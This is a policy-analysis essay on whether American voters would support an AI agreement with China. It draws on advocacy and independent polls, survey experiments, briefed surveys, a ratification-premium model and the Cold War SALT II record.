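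Americans who distrust China but support an agreement may want strict verification. Someone who doubts Beijing's word has little reason to accept a promise, but could accept an agreement that lets inspectors see what is running in Chinese data centers. CISSM found 74% support for a weapons treaty with an enforcement agency, which fits this explanation, though that result alone doesn't show whether including the agency persuaded anyone to support the treaty.

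They may also think an agreement is worth the risk. Suppose a voter puts the chance that China complies at *p*, the benefit if both countries comply at *B*, and the loss if only the United States does at *C*, all compared with having no agreement. On average, the agreement leaves America better off if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If the benefit is four times the loss, the voter should support the agreement whenever the chance of compliance is above 20%. A person who thinks AI could destroy humanity might think the benefit is even larger. If the loss is four times the benefit, the chance of compliance must be above 80%.

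Verification changes this calculation by reducing the expected loss from cheating. For example, a voter might consider the benefit of compliance equal to the loss from cheating and put the chance that China complies at 30%. Without inspections, the expected benefit is 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.7, so the voter should oppose the agreement. If inspections would catch 70% of cheating early enough to prevent any loss, the expected loss falls to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the voter should support the agreement without trusting China any more than before.

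By the same reasoning, distrust should matter less for some types of agreement. If China is dishonest, the United States would lose almost nothing from talks or a channel for reporting AI incidents, because neither limits what the United States can build. It could lose a lot from a mutual cap on training. If voters reason this way, those who distrust China should support talks about as much as other voters do but be much less willing to support a cap.

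Finally, people may be agreeing with something because it sounds pleasant. Few would object to the phrase "international cooperation on AI safety", and survey respondents tend to agree with statements when they have no firm opinion. In Bryson Gillette's survey, for example, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, but even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both.

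In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, but only 21% of the same respondents chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over mandatory safeguards. The two proposals differ, since AI could become more powerful without being smarter than humans. Still, many of the 82% seem to have been endorsing a principle rather than asking the government to stop development.

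A pollster could separate these explanations fairly cheaply, most usefully by telling a random half of the sample that an agreement with China would rely on each government's word, and the other half that it would include inspections in both countries. If support among people who distrust China is much higher for the version with inspections, many of them want verification. That version should mention that Chinese inspectors would also visit American data centers, because verification is popular partly because people imagine that only the other side would be inspected.

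The pollster could identify people who think the agreement is worth the risk by asking how likely China is to comply, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how harmful it would be if only the United States complied. Supporters who think China is unlikely to comply but see little harm in being cheated have a consistent position. A follow-up question could describe a violation and ask whether America should leave the agreement, demand corrections or carry on. Supporters who had never considered a violation would probably give widely varying answers.

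People's tendency to agree with pleasant wording is the easiest problem to detect. Pollsters could ask half the sample whether they agree that the United States should seek an AI agreement with China, and the other half whether they agree that it should refuse one. If majorities of both halves agree, neither figure is strong evidence of public opinion. It would also help to have respondents choose between the two positions after reading a strong argument for each, to offer "no opinion" as an answer, and to ask how certain they are.

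### How far to trust the advocacy polls

Much of this evidence comes from groups that want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligent AI. The AI Policy Institute's sister organization, the AI Policy Network, promotes its own policy agenda in Washington. America's New Majority Project works to help conservative candidates and activists. These groups differ in how much they let others check their evidence.

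The AI Policy Institute's polling is the easiest to check, because the institute published the full wording of its June 2026 questions, the overall results and the results by group. These show that it overstated some of its own findings. The heading of one chart, which shows eight oversight measures, says that every measure tested had more than 65% support among Republicans. The institute did not hide the lower results, however. A fuller list on the page before includes government-led safety standards, which 61% of Republicans favored, and coordination with allies, which 49% favored.

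The institute also reports its precision more carefully than some other pollsters. Its margin of error, 4.2 points for 1,007 voters, accounts for weighting and means that the sample is about as precise as a random sample of 540 people. Bryson Gillette and America's New Majority Project both report 2.2 points for 2,000 people, the textbook figure without adjustment for weighting, so their true margins are probably larger. Bryson Gillette also describes all its respondents as randomly selected, although some came from an online panel, and choosing people at random from a panel of volunteers does not produce a random sample of the country.

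Pollsters often leave some questions out of a release, even when they have nothing to promote. YouGov noted that its survey on the nuclear treaty included 68 other questions that it did not report there. Earlier questions can affect later answers, so a reader needs the whole questionnaire, in order, to judge a result. For example, just before answering about a pause, Bryson Gillette's respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within weeks or months.

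Press coverage leaves out even more. The AI Policy Institute gave its 2024 poll on China exclusively to TIME, whose report opened with the finding that a large majority of voters doubted the case for racing ahead. Repeated polls by the same group are also a weak check, because any flaw in the method would affect all of them. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), 81% of likely voters preferred guardrails to no regulation, both in states with competitive Senate races and in toss-up House districts. The institute found a similar share, 78%, nationally in June.

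Comparing results from groups with opposing aims is a better check. America's New Majority Project warns that limits on American AI could help China, and the AI Policy Institute wants stricter rules, yet both found that roughly two-thirds or more of voters favored limits or safeguards when the question mentioned no drawbacks. Results that run against the sponsor's aims also deserve somewhat more trust. After America's New Majority Project warned respondents about China, 50% still wanted limits, and the AI Policy Institute found that fewer than half of Republicans wanted to coordinate with allies.

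Independent pollsters confirm the advocacy groups' main finding about domestic regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The AP-NORC results on human control, which Labow published with the full methods, are similar.

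Support for a pause is lower in the independent polls. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and the 30% who favored stopping it in Quinnipiac's poll is less than half the share that supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Offering a slowdown as an alternative probably explains much of the difference. The AI Policy Institute found a similar effect when it asked about local data centers. Support for an identically worded ban was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

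Support for working with other countries on AI also varies between polls. Among respondents with an opinion, 68% in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported shared standards with allies, while 51% in the Fox News poll preferred coordination to acting independently. Fox did not describe the partners as allies, and many Americans find acting independently attractive in itself. Because China is not an ally, the Fox result is probably the better guide to how voters would first react to an agreement with Beijing.

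## Experiments and briefed surveys: what changes people's answers

Voters' first reaction to an agreement with Beijing may matter less than what they think after weeks of argument about it. Ordinary polls reveal little about these later views, but survey experiments and briefed surveys reveal more. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. In a briefed survey, everyone reads the same background and the main arguments on each side before answering.

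### Why random assignment shows cause

Suppose a poll finds that people who have heard warnings about an AI arms race are more willing to cooperate with China. The warnings may have persuaded them, or people who come across such warnings may be more worried about war in general and might have favored cooperation anyway. Pollsters can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as education.

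Random assignment solves this problem. If a computer picks at random who reads the warning, the readers and the non-readers will be alike on average in education, party, fear of war and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their answers then comes from the warning or from chance. The effect is the average answer with the message minus the average answer without it. For percentages, its margin of error at the usual 95% level is

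margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. With 500 people in each group and support near 50%, the margin is 6.2 points. An experiment of that size will usually detect a ten-point effect but can easily miss one of three or four points.

Asking the same people several versions of a question gives weaker evidence than asking each version of a separate group, because people can remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. The AI Policy Institute put its eight questions on AI oversight to the same 1,007 voters.

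Most experiments measure how one message, read once, changes an answer given moments later. They rarely show whether the effect lasts a week or persists after people hear the other side's reply.

### Four versions of an arms race

The experiment closest to the subject of an AI agreement with Beijing is from 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one further message:

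- **Nationalist:** The United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** Both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. Elon Musk warned that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
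- **Common humanity:** This gave the same warning about losing control but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but thought that, with proper management, it could also do good.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Its examples of cooperation were joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and a commitment by both countries to common safety standards.

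| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The cooperation statement is a rare direct test of opinion on AI agreements with China, and it even mentioned a drawback. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one in the control group, although they fell just short of a majority because so many people were neutral or unsure. But the statement covered more than an agreement, so someone who liked safety standards but not joint research had to give a single answer to both. People also tend to agree with statements put to them, and just as many agreed with the statement on military investment. The survey took place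 in 2018, before opinion of China fell to its 2023 low.

None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. Support ranged from 46% to 51%, and the gap between each message group and the control group was well within the margin of error.

Only the war-risk message appeared to change support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27%, which refers to the average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average fell from about 0.61 in the control group to about 0.45 in the group shown the message. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

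Even this effect may be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements gave six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The common-humanity message described the danger in the same words as the war-risk message but did not reduce support for investment. Musk's quotation, which blamed competition between nations, may have been more persuasive than Hawking's, which ended on a hopeful note. But if the danger itself persuaded people, the two groups together should show an effect. Combining them roughly halves the drop, to a size that could easily be chance.

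The nationalist message did not raise support for investment, probably because everyone had already read about an arms race with China and a call to win it added little. Every group read about the race before answering, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning China lowers support for caution, as the trade-off polls suggest.

Zhang and Dafoe's clearest result is that people's answers about building up military AI were almost unrelated to their answers about cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone treated the policies as opposites and 0 that one answer did not help predict the other. It was a little stronger, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk message, according to *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to their report. Most respondents did not see the two policies as alternatives, which fits later polls in which the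 same people want both American leadership and safety rules.

In the same survey, respondents estimated how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on various AI problems. The average estimate was 48% for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and 40% for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy. Respondents gave cooperation on safety nearly even odds, so they were far from certain it would fail. But they were estimating whether the countries could cooperate, which is easier to believe than that Beijing would keep a promise.

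No one appears to have published a replication of the arms race experiment. It would be worth repeating, since far more Americans now use AI and have an opinion about it.

### When people hear both sides

The Program for Public Consultation runs briefed surveys to find out what people would want if they understood an issue, which may differ from what they want now. Experts from each side of the debate review the briefing material to check that it is balanced and includes the strongest arguments available.

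The Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers a survey of 3,610 registered voters on February 16–23, 2024. Two of the nine proposals were international. The first was an agency for large-scale AI projects, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. It would set standards and could monitor and inspect projects for compliance. The second was a treaty against weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control, with an agency to enforce it. The program repeated the treaty question with 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. CISSM took its figure of 74% from this 2025 survey, so CISSM's result and the program's 2025 result are the same piece of evidence.

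| Proposal | Survey | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency to inspect large AI projects | February 2024 | 77% | 71% | 84% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | February 2024 | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | August 2025 | 74% | 75% | 77% |

The 2024 respondents supported the international agency about as much as a new federal agency for AI, which 74% of all voters and 68% of Republicans favored. Republican support was three points higher for the international agency than for the federal one. It would probably have been noticeably lower if Republicans objected strongly to international bodies as such.

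In 2025, most respondents found the arguments against the weapons treaty convincing, but more found the arguments for it convincing. The shares were 60–64% and 74–81%, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One argument against the treaty was that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Another was that restraint by the United States and its allies could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons, which is essentially the argument against slowing down while China does not. The arguments in favor included the risk that the weapons would get out of control, and that nobody would know the dangers until someone deployed them.

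At least 34% of respondents (74% + 60% − 100%) must have found an argument against the treaty convincing and supported the treaty anyway. These people saw the possibility that an enemy would take advantage as a drawback, but not a decisive one. In 2024, majorities likewise found many of the objections to the nine proposals convincing, including the objection that international agencies may abuse their power.

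Support for the treaty fell by seven points between the two surveys, more than the margins of error can easily explain. Democratic support fell by eight points and Republican support by only two. But the earlier survey covered registered voters and the later one covered all adults, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds. In the later survey, support within each party was above the overall 74%, so it was lower among people who identify with neither.

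The 2025 release also breaks down support by the partisan lean of respondents' states. In the most Republican states, where about a quarter of the respondents live, 71% wanted the treaty, compared with 76% in the most Democratic ones. This matters because a treaty needs votes from senators of both parties.

Everyone in these surveys got the briefing, so they are not experiments, and support might have been just as high or higher without it. To measure the effect of the briefing, the program would have to ask a randomly chosen group the final question with no preparation. Its respondents were also volunteers from online panels, and people willing to work through long briefings may be more open to detailed policy proposals than most people are.

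The surveys show that a majority can still support a proposal after reading a fair presentation of the case against it. This is a harder test than a question that mentions no drawbacks, but an easier one than a Senate fight, in which opponents can repeat one alarming argument many times. Neither survey named China as a party to the treaty or the agency, so respondents who found it acceptable for an international agency to inspect "large-scale AI" may not have pictured Chinese officials among the inspectors.

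### International rules against national ones

People can support an international agency and still prefer national rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested which people prefer with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans.

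Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in purpose (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). For example, a respondent might have to choose between international safety rules written by governments and national safety rules written by firms.

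A computer set the features at random, so international proposals were no more likely than national ones to favor safety or to come from governments. If people chose the international proposals more often, the word "international" must have been the reason. Researchers can therefore estimate each feature's effect separately, even though respondents judge only whole packages.

Across all seven countries, a proposal's chance of winning was 12 points higher if it put safety first than if it put innovation first. Making rules international rather than national helped about a quarter as much, or roughly three points. That advantage was larger for warfare than for the workplace or policing, which may partly explain why the Program for Public Consultation found so much support for a treaty on weapons.

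Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety, but they showed no clear preference between national and international rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to support international governance because of their countries' competitive position. That is plausible, but the study included only two such countries, so other differences between them and the rest could also explain the pattern.

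Americans showed no preference even though they judged about 18,000 pairs of proposals in all, enough to detect a gap of around two points. If they lean one way on average, they lean only slightly. The average could still hide large groups that lean in opposite directions, as Democrats and Republicans did in the Fox News poll.

Of the American respondents, 43.5% failed a difficult attention check, which told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick two particular answers. Restricting the analysis to people who passed made little difference to the results.

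The experiment and the briefed surveys together suggest that most Americans accept international rules on AI but do not particularly prefer them to national ones. Respondents also rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint across the seven countries. A president could probably propose an international agreement without offending most voters, but making it international would not win many over.

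### Why a hawk may pay less for a deal

Support for an agreement may also depend on who makes it. The common saying that only Nixon could go to China means that Richard Nixon's long record as an anti-communist protected him from charges of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. A hawk is someone known for favoring military pressure over diplomacy, and a dove is someone known for favoring diplomacy.

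History is a poor test of the saying, because doves may attempt reconciliation only when they expect voters to accept it. They would then rarely fail, however much or little voters trusted them. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, avoided this problem with a series of survey experiments, and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with a foreign enemy. The usual explanation is that a hawk who unexpectedly seeks reconciliation reassures voters that the policy is sound.

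Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, apply a similar logic to the Senate. They use a mathematical model and compare it with the history of four arms control agreements, so theirs is not an experiment. In the model, the value that politician *i* places on a given level of military spending is

*U*ᵢ = (1 − *m*) + *g*ᵢ × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the same share for the rival. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two sides are competing for, multiplied by *g*ᵢ, which is how much the politician cares about it and is higher for hawks.

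For example, suppose both countries spend 20% of their resources on the military and a treaty would reduce this to 10% each. If the rival complies, the balance of power stays even and the country saves 10% of its resources, so hawks and doves both gain 0.1. If the rival cheats and keeps spending 20%, the country's share of the prize falls from a half to a third. The treaty then changes the politician's total by 0.1 − *g*ᵢ/6. A hawk with a *g* of 1 loses about 0.07, but a dove with a *g* of 0.4 still gains about 0.03, because the dove wanted lower spending anyway.

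The hawk's advantage follows from this difference:

1. The president has better information than most senators about whether the rival will comply.
2. A hawk would sign only if that information were reassuring, so the hawk's signature is itself evidence that the treaty is safe.
3. A dove might sign either way, so the dove's signature is weaker evidence.
4. Senators who doubt the dove look to a colleague who specializes in defense and knows what the president knows. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than other senators, so they may dislike even a safe treaty.
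5. The dove wins the specialist's endorsement by offering something in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover.

The second and third steps can be put in numbers. If senators start with a probability *q* that the rival will comply, and *s* is the chance that the president would sign even if the rival were going to cheat, then after a signature they should put the probability of compliance at

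*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*)

If *q* is 50%, it rises to 100% when a hawk who would never sign a bad treaty (*s* = 0) signs the treaty. It rises to 67% when the signer is a dove who would sign half of the bad ones, and stays at 50% when the signer is a dove who would sign all of them.

In the model, an endorsement is informative even when the president gave the specialist something in exchange for it. The specialist would demand much more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. Senators can see what the president gave, and if it was modest, they can infer that the treaty is probably safe.

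Kreps and her colleagues call this extra burden on doves the ratification premium. In their view, a dove can make the same deals as a hawk but has to give up more politically to make them. For example, if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could also have gone to China, but it would have hurt him more politically.

Their more recent pair of cases shows the difference. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads by 95 to 0 in 2003, without major concessions. It approved Barack Obama's New START treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010, after he agreed to a large program to modernize the American nuclear arsenal. Every Democratic senator who voted supported New START, but only a third of Republicans did.

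In Senate votes since 1945, the difference comes mostly from Republican senators. Between 88% and 100% of them voted for each of the nine agreements that Republican presidents signed. On the five signed by Democrats that reached a vote, Republican support ranged from 100% down to 7%, for the nuclear test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999. At least 83% of Democratic senators voted for each of the fourteen. But Democratic presidents have won approval for most of their treaties, as the model predicts if they are willing to offer senators something in return.

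This record doesn't prove that reputation is what matters. The treaties differed in content, and senators may simply oppose presidents from the other party. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives are hard to tell apart, because a senator who wants to deny the president a victory votes the same way as a more hawkish one. Their model predicts that growing polarization will raise the premium for Democrats, giving them more reason to bypass the Senate with executive agreements.

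The model also leaves out voters, on the grounds that few follow arms control closely. In a December 2010 Pew survey, just before the vote on New START, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Mattes and Weeks' experiments are therefore better evidence on public opinion, while the model is more useful for judging what a president would have to offer the Senate.

For an AI agreement, the premium might be more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. Voters would probably like tighter chip controls, since most of those surveyed by American Compass wanted to ban sales of AI chips to China altogether. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Jimmy Carter and Obama offered to spend more on defense, but chip controls would affect China directly, and Beijing could refuse the agreement if the premium included them. A Republican such as Trump, who pursued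 talks with Xi in 2026, would presumably have to offer less than a Democrat.

### How Americans respond to a rival's concessions

A hawkish reputation may help a leader at home but hurt them abroad. In two experiments in April and May 2021, each with more than 2,000 American adults, researchers described a future Russian president who closes some of his country's Arctic military bases and says he hopes for common ground with the United States. They randomly varied whether he was a hawk or a dove and how many bases he closed, then asked whether the United States should close bases too.

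One experiment used a scenario in which the United States started with nine Arctic bases and Russia with seven. When Russia closed one base, about 30% of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% if he was a dove. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. Americans have little confidence in Xi, so they might discount his concessions as they did the Russian hawk's.

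In the other experiment, Russia began with nine bases and the United States with seven. When Russia closed one base, only 18% wanted to reciprocate, and the Russian leader's reputation made almost no difference. When Russia closed seven, which left it with fewer than the United States, support for reciprocating rose to 44%.

These results suggest that Americans' reactions to a mutual limit on AI would depend on who they think is ahead. People in the second experiment were unwilling to accept a cut that would leave America weaker, even though Russia had moved first and many believed its leader was sincere. Many voters who think China leads in AI might therefore see an equal slowdown as accepting second place. But the comparison is loose, since a lead in AI is harder to measure than a number of military bases. The experiments also described one country's gesture and a possible response, whereas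 an AI agreement would commit both sides at once.

### The missing test

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the verification, reciprocity or partner country of an AI agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest, but they described the rules in their proposals only as applying at the "international level".

The most important untested question is whether inspections in both countries would increase support for an agreement that names China. Negotiators can change how each side checks the other, and since inspections are among the hardest terms to agree on, it would help to know how much public support they would add. Testing the effect of China's name would also be useful, since it would show how far polls about "other nations" overstate support, but negotiators can't change who the partner is.

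The basic version, which compares support with and without inspections, is cheap to run. If half the sample reads each wording, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.96/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of respondents, so about 1,540 people would be enough to measure the effect to within five points. Measuring it as precisely among people with no trust in Beijing to comply, about three-quarters of voters in 2024, would take roughly 2,100 respondents in total. The researchers should ask about trust in a separate survey some days earlier, so that the question does not remind people of Chinese cheating just before they judge the agreement.

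Researchers need a larger sample to learn whether inspections help more with one group than another. Measuring the difference between their effects on Republicans and Democrats to within five points would take about 1,540 people in each of four groups, or more than 6,000 partisans in all. The larger sample would be worth the cost because a treaty would need Republican votes, and inspections might reassure Republicans who distrust China but alarm other Republicans who dislike foreign inspectors.

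The experiment should also test an opposing argument. After the first answer, a random half of each group could read that China will cheat and overtake the United States, and everyone could then answer again. If inspections raise support at first but do not keep it from falling after that argument, a president could not count on them to maintain support during a Senate debate. If support falls less with inspections than without them, the terms of an agreement can partly overcome distrust of China.

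## The Cold War record: arms control with a disliked rival

Nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union is the closest thing to a test of whether American voters will accept a binding agreement with a government they dislike. Most Americans expected Moscow to cheat, yet from the early 1970s large majorities wanted agreements with it. Support for a particular treaty could be far lower, as President Jimmy Carter found in 1979.

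### Dislike and support, side by side

Smith's *The Polls* collects American ratings of the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1982. Gallup and the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked people to rate the country from +5 (like very much) to −5 (dislike very much), and Smith sorted the answers into favorable, mixed and unfavorable. Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989) uses more than 500 surveys to study public opinion on arms control.

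| Year | Unfavorable to the Soviet Union | What pollsters asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 43% (Gallup, May) | An agreement limiting anti-missile systems (Harris, February) | 74% | 13% |
| 1979 | 49% (Gallup, February) | A new agreement "which would limit nuclear weapons" (NBC/AP, March) | 71% | 18% |
| 1979 | 49% (Gallup, February) | Whether the Senate should vote for the SALT II treaty (Roper, September) | 30% | 39% |
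| 1980 | 73% (Gallup, January) | Whether the Senate should vote for SALT II (Roper, January) | 22% | 42% |
| 1982 | 61% (NORC, March) | A nuclear freeze (CBS/New York Times, May) | 72% | 21% |
| 1987 | | "We should not sign any agreements", because the Soviets will not keep their end (Marttila & Kiley, October) | 45% disagreed | 50% agreed |

The freeze figures are inferred from the sizes of two groups that got different follow-up questions. CBS and the Times asked one question of the 79% who favored a freeze or had no view, and another of the 28% who opposed it or had no view. The ratings are not comparable with the 71% of Americans who viewed China unfavorably in Pew's March 2026 survey, because Pew offers no middle answer.

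Americans were more hostile to the Soviet Union in 1982 than in early 1979, but the freeze was far more popular than SALT II, so dislike alone doesn't explain these results. One difference is that the freeze was a simple idea for both countries to stop building nuclear weapons, while SALT II was a finished text with details that opponents could attack.

Voters also backed the freeze in ballot measures. According to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, about 30% of American voters considered such measures in 1982, and New Jersey's nonbinding one passed in every county. The movement won in eight states that November, although TIME reported that 39% of Americans agreed with President Ronald Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" its leaders.

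### SALT II: popular in principle, weak as a treaty

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,250 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Polls on the treaty had already given conflicting results. In May, Harris found 76% in favor of the two countries "coming to a new SALT arms agreement". At about the same time, Roper described the limits, mentioned the controversy and asked how the Senate should vote. Only 33% said for the treaty.

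Graham reports that Carter's pollster, Pat Caddell, expected the public's strong support for arms control to carry over to the SALT II treaty. Opinion analysts at the State Department thought that support for arms control and support for the treaty were separate questions, and surveys by NBC and the Associated Press (AP) that included both questions showed that the analysts were right. In September 1979, 62% of Americans still favored an agreement limiting nuclear weapons, but among people who had heard enough about SALT II to have an opinion, opponents outnumbered supporters.

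| Date | Roper: Senate should vote for | Roper: against | NBC/AP: favor | NBC/AP: oppose | NBC/AP: not heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1978 | 42% | 20% | | | |
| January 1979 | 40% | 21% | | | |
| March 1979 | | | 13% | 6% | 79% |
| April–May 1979 | 33% | 24% | 26% | 7% | 64% |
| July 1979 | 31% | 29% | 21% | 17% | 58% |
| September 1979 | 30% | 39% | 20% | 23% | 54% |
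| October–November 1979 | 30% | 35% | 25% | 26% | 44% |
| January 1980 | 22% | 42% | | | |
| November 1980 | 26% | 36% | | | |

*The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt 1982) describes a steep fall in support for the treaty in NBC/AP polls, from 72% in April to 43% in September. Those percentages exclude people who had not heard enough about it. Among all respondents, support fell only from 26% to 20%, while opposition rose from 7% to 23%. The main change was that most people who learned about the treaty that summer came to oppose it.

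Roper's early figure of 42% probably included many people with no firm view. In a January 1979 CBS/New York Times poll, only 23% of Americans knew that the SALT talks were between the United States and the Soviet Union. People who have barely heard of a treaty can easily approve of limiting missiles and then change their minds when a senator calls the limits unfair.

Both sides of the SALT II debate complained about the polls or commissioned their own. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, used a Harris survey in *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II* to argue that pollsters can write questions to sell a policy. The Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the treaty, commissioned a poll in March 1979 that was slanted against it and gave respondents no way to express moderate support. The poll found that 8% "strongly" supported SALT II, 12% found it disappointing but would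 support it, and 42% wanted more protection for the United States first.

### Did opinion or events stop the treaty?

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, and in early January Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty. The Senate never voted on it. In a Harris poll that month, 71% of Americans favored the delay and 19% opposed it, though only 12% thought it would be very effective at discouraging further Soviet invasions.

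Public opinion had turned against the treaty before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In Roper's polls, supporters led opponents by 22 points in late 1978, but trailed by 5 points in October–November 1979 and by 20 in January 1980. So 27 points of the 42-point swing came before the invasion. The remaining 15 points may not all be due to Afghanistan, because Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November.

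Officials' disclosure in late summer 1979 that a Soviet combat brigade was stationed in Cuba had already increased opposition to the SALT II treaty. In Roper's polls, opposition rose from 29% in July to 39% in September, then fell to 35% within two months, while support hardly changed.

The size of the Cuba effect depends on the question. In October, Harris found that 63% agreed the Senate should refuse to ratify SALT II unless the troops left. When Gallup let people say in their own words what the United States should do about the troops, only 2% mentioned the treaty. Most people do not seem to have connected the troops with the treaty on their own.

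Smith attributes the reversal in public opinion on SALT II to the brigade and to publicity about opposition in the Senate. Graham thinks instead that the public was already becoming more hawkish, and that groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger moved support for the treaty by at most 10 points. The timing partly supports Graham, since the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defense rose from 12% in 1973 to 26% in March 1976, months before the Committee's launch. But Roper's measure of support for the treaty fell by only 12 points before the invasion, so such groups could have caused most of the decline.

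Senate approval of SALT II was in doubt from the beginning. In early 1977 the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as Carter's chief arms negotiator by only 58 to 40, and the 40 votes against him were more than the 34 needed to block a treaty. In TIME's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, the majority whip, Alan Cranston, predicted "very tough sledding" for the treaty before Carter signed it. Few senators had reason to fear voters either way. When the Committee's poll asked how people would react if their senator voted against SALT II, 61% said it wouldn't make much difference.

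Platt blames Carter's political management more than the treaty's contents or Soviet conduct. For two years the administration presented SALT II as a modest step, said little about Soviet concessions and let the negotiations drag on. For example, the treaty required the Soviets to destroy several hundred missiles and the Americans none, but Graham notes that officials left this to the end of their speeches because it had little strategic importance. Emphasizing it might have reassured voters, whose doubts were closely tied to their low confidence in the American negotiators.

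Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty if the negotiations had ended 8 to 12 months earlier. He had an interest in blaming the timing, and Graham, who worked at the government's arms control agency under Carter, may have had his own grudges. Still, their accounts are compatible. The invasion explains why the Senate stopped considering SALT II that January, but the treaty had already lost its lead in the polls and may never have had 67 votes.

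Americans still supported arms control afterward. In November 1980, 64% told Harris they agreed with President-elect Reagan about scrapping SALT II and negotiating a new agreement, and 84% thought it vital for the two countries to reach one. At least 48% (64% + 84% − 100%) held both views. Reagan's administration kept to the limits of the unratified treaty for several years.

### What cheating and inferiority did to support

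Many Americans who expected the Soviets to cheat wanted an agreement anyway. In a May 1979 Harris poll, 76% favored a SALT agreement and 72% agreed that the Russians would probably find a way to cheat on it, so at least 48% gave both answers. In August 1978, NBC and the AP found that 71% favored a new agreement and 69% thought the Soviets could not be trusted to keep agreements, an overlap of at least 40%. In 2024, a similar share of voters, 74%, had no trust that China would comply with AI limits.

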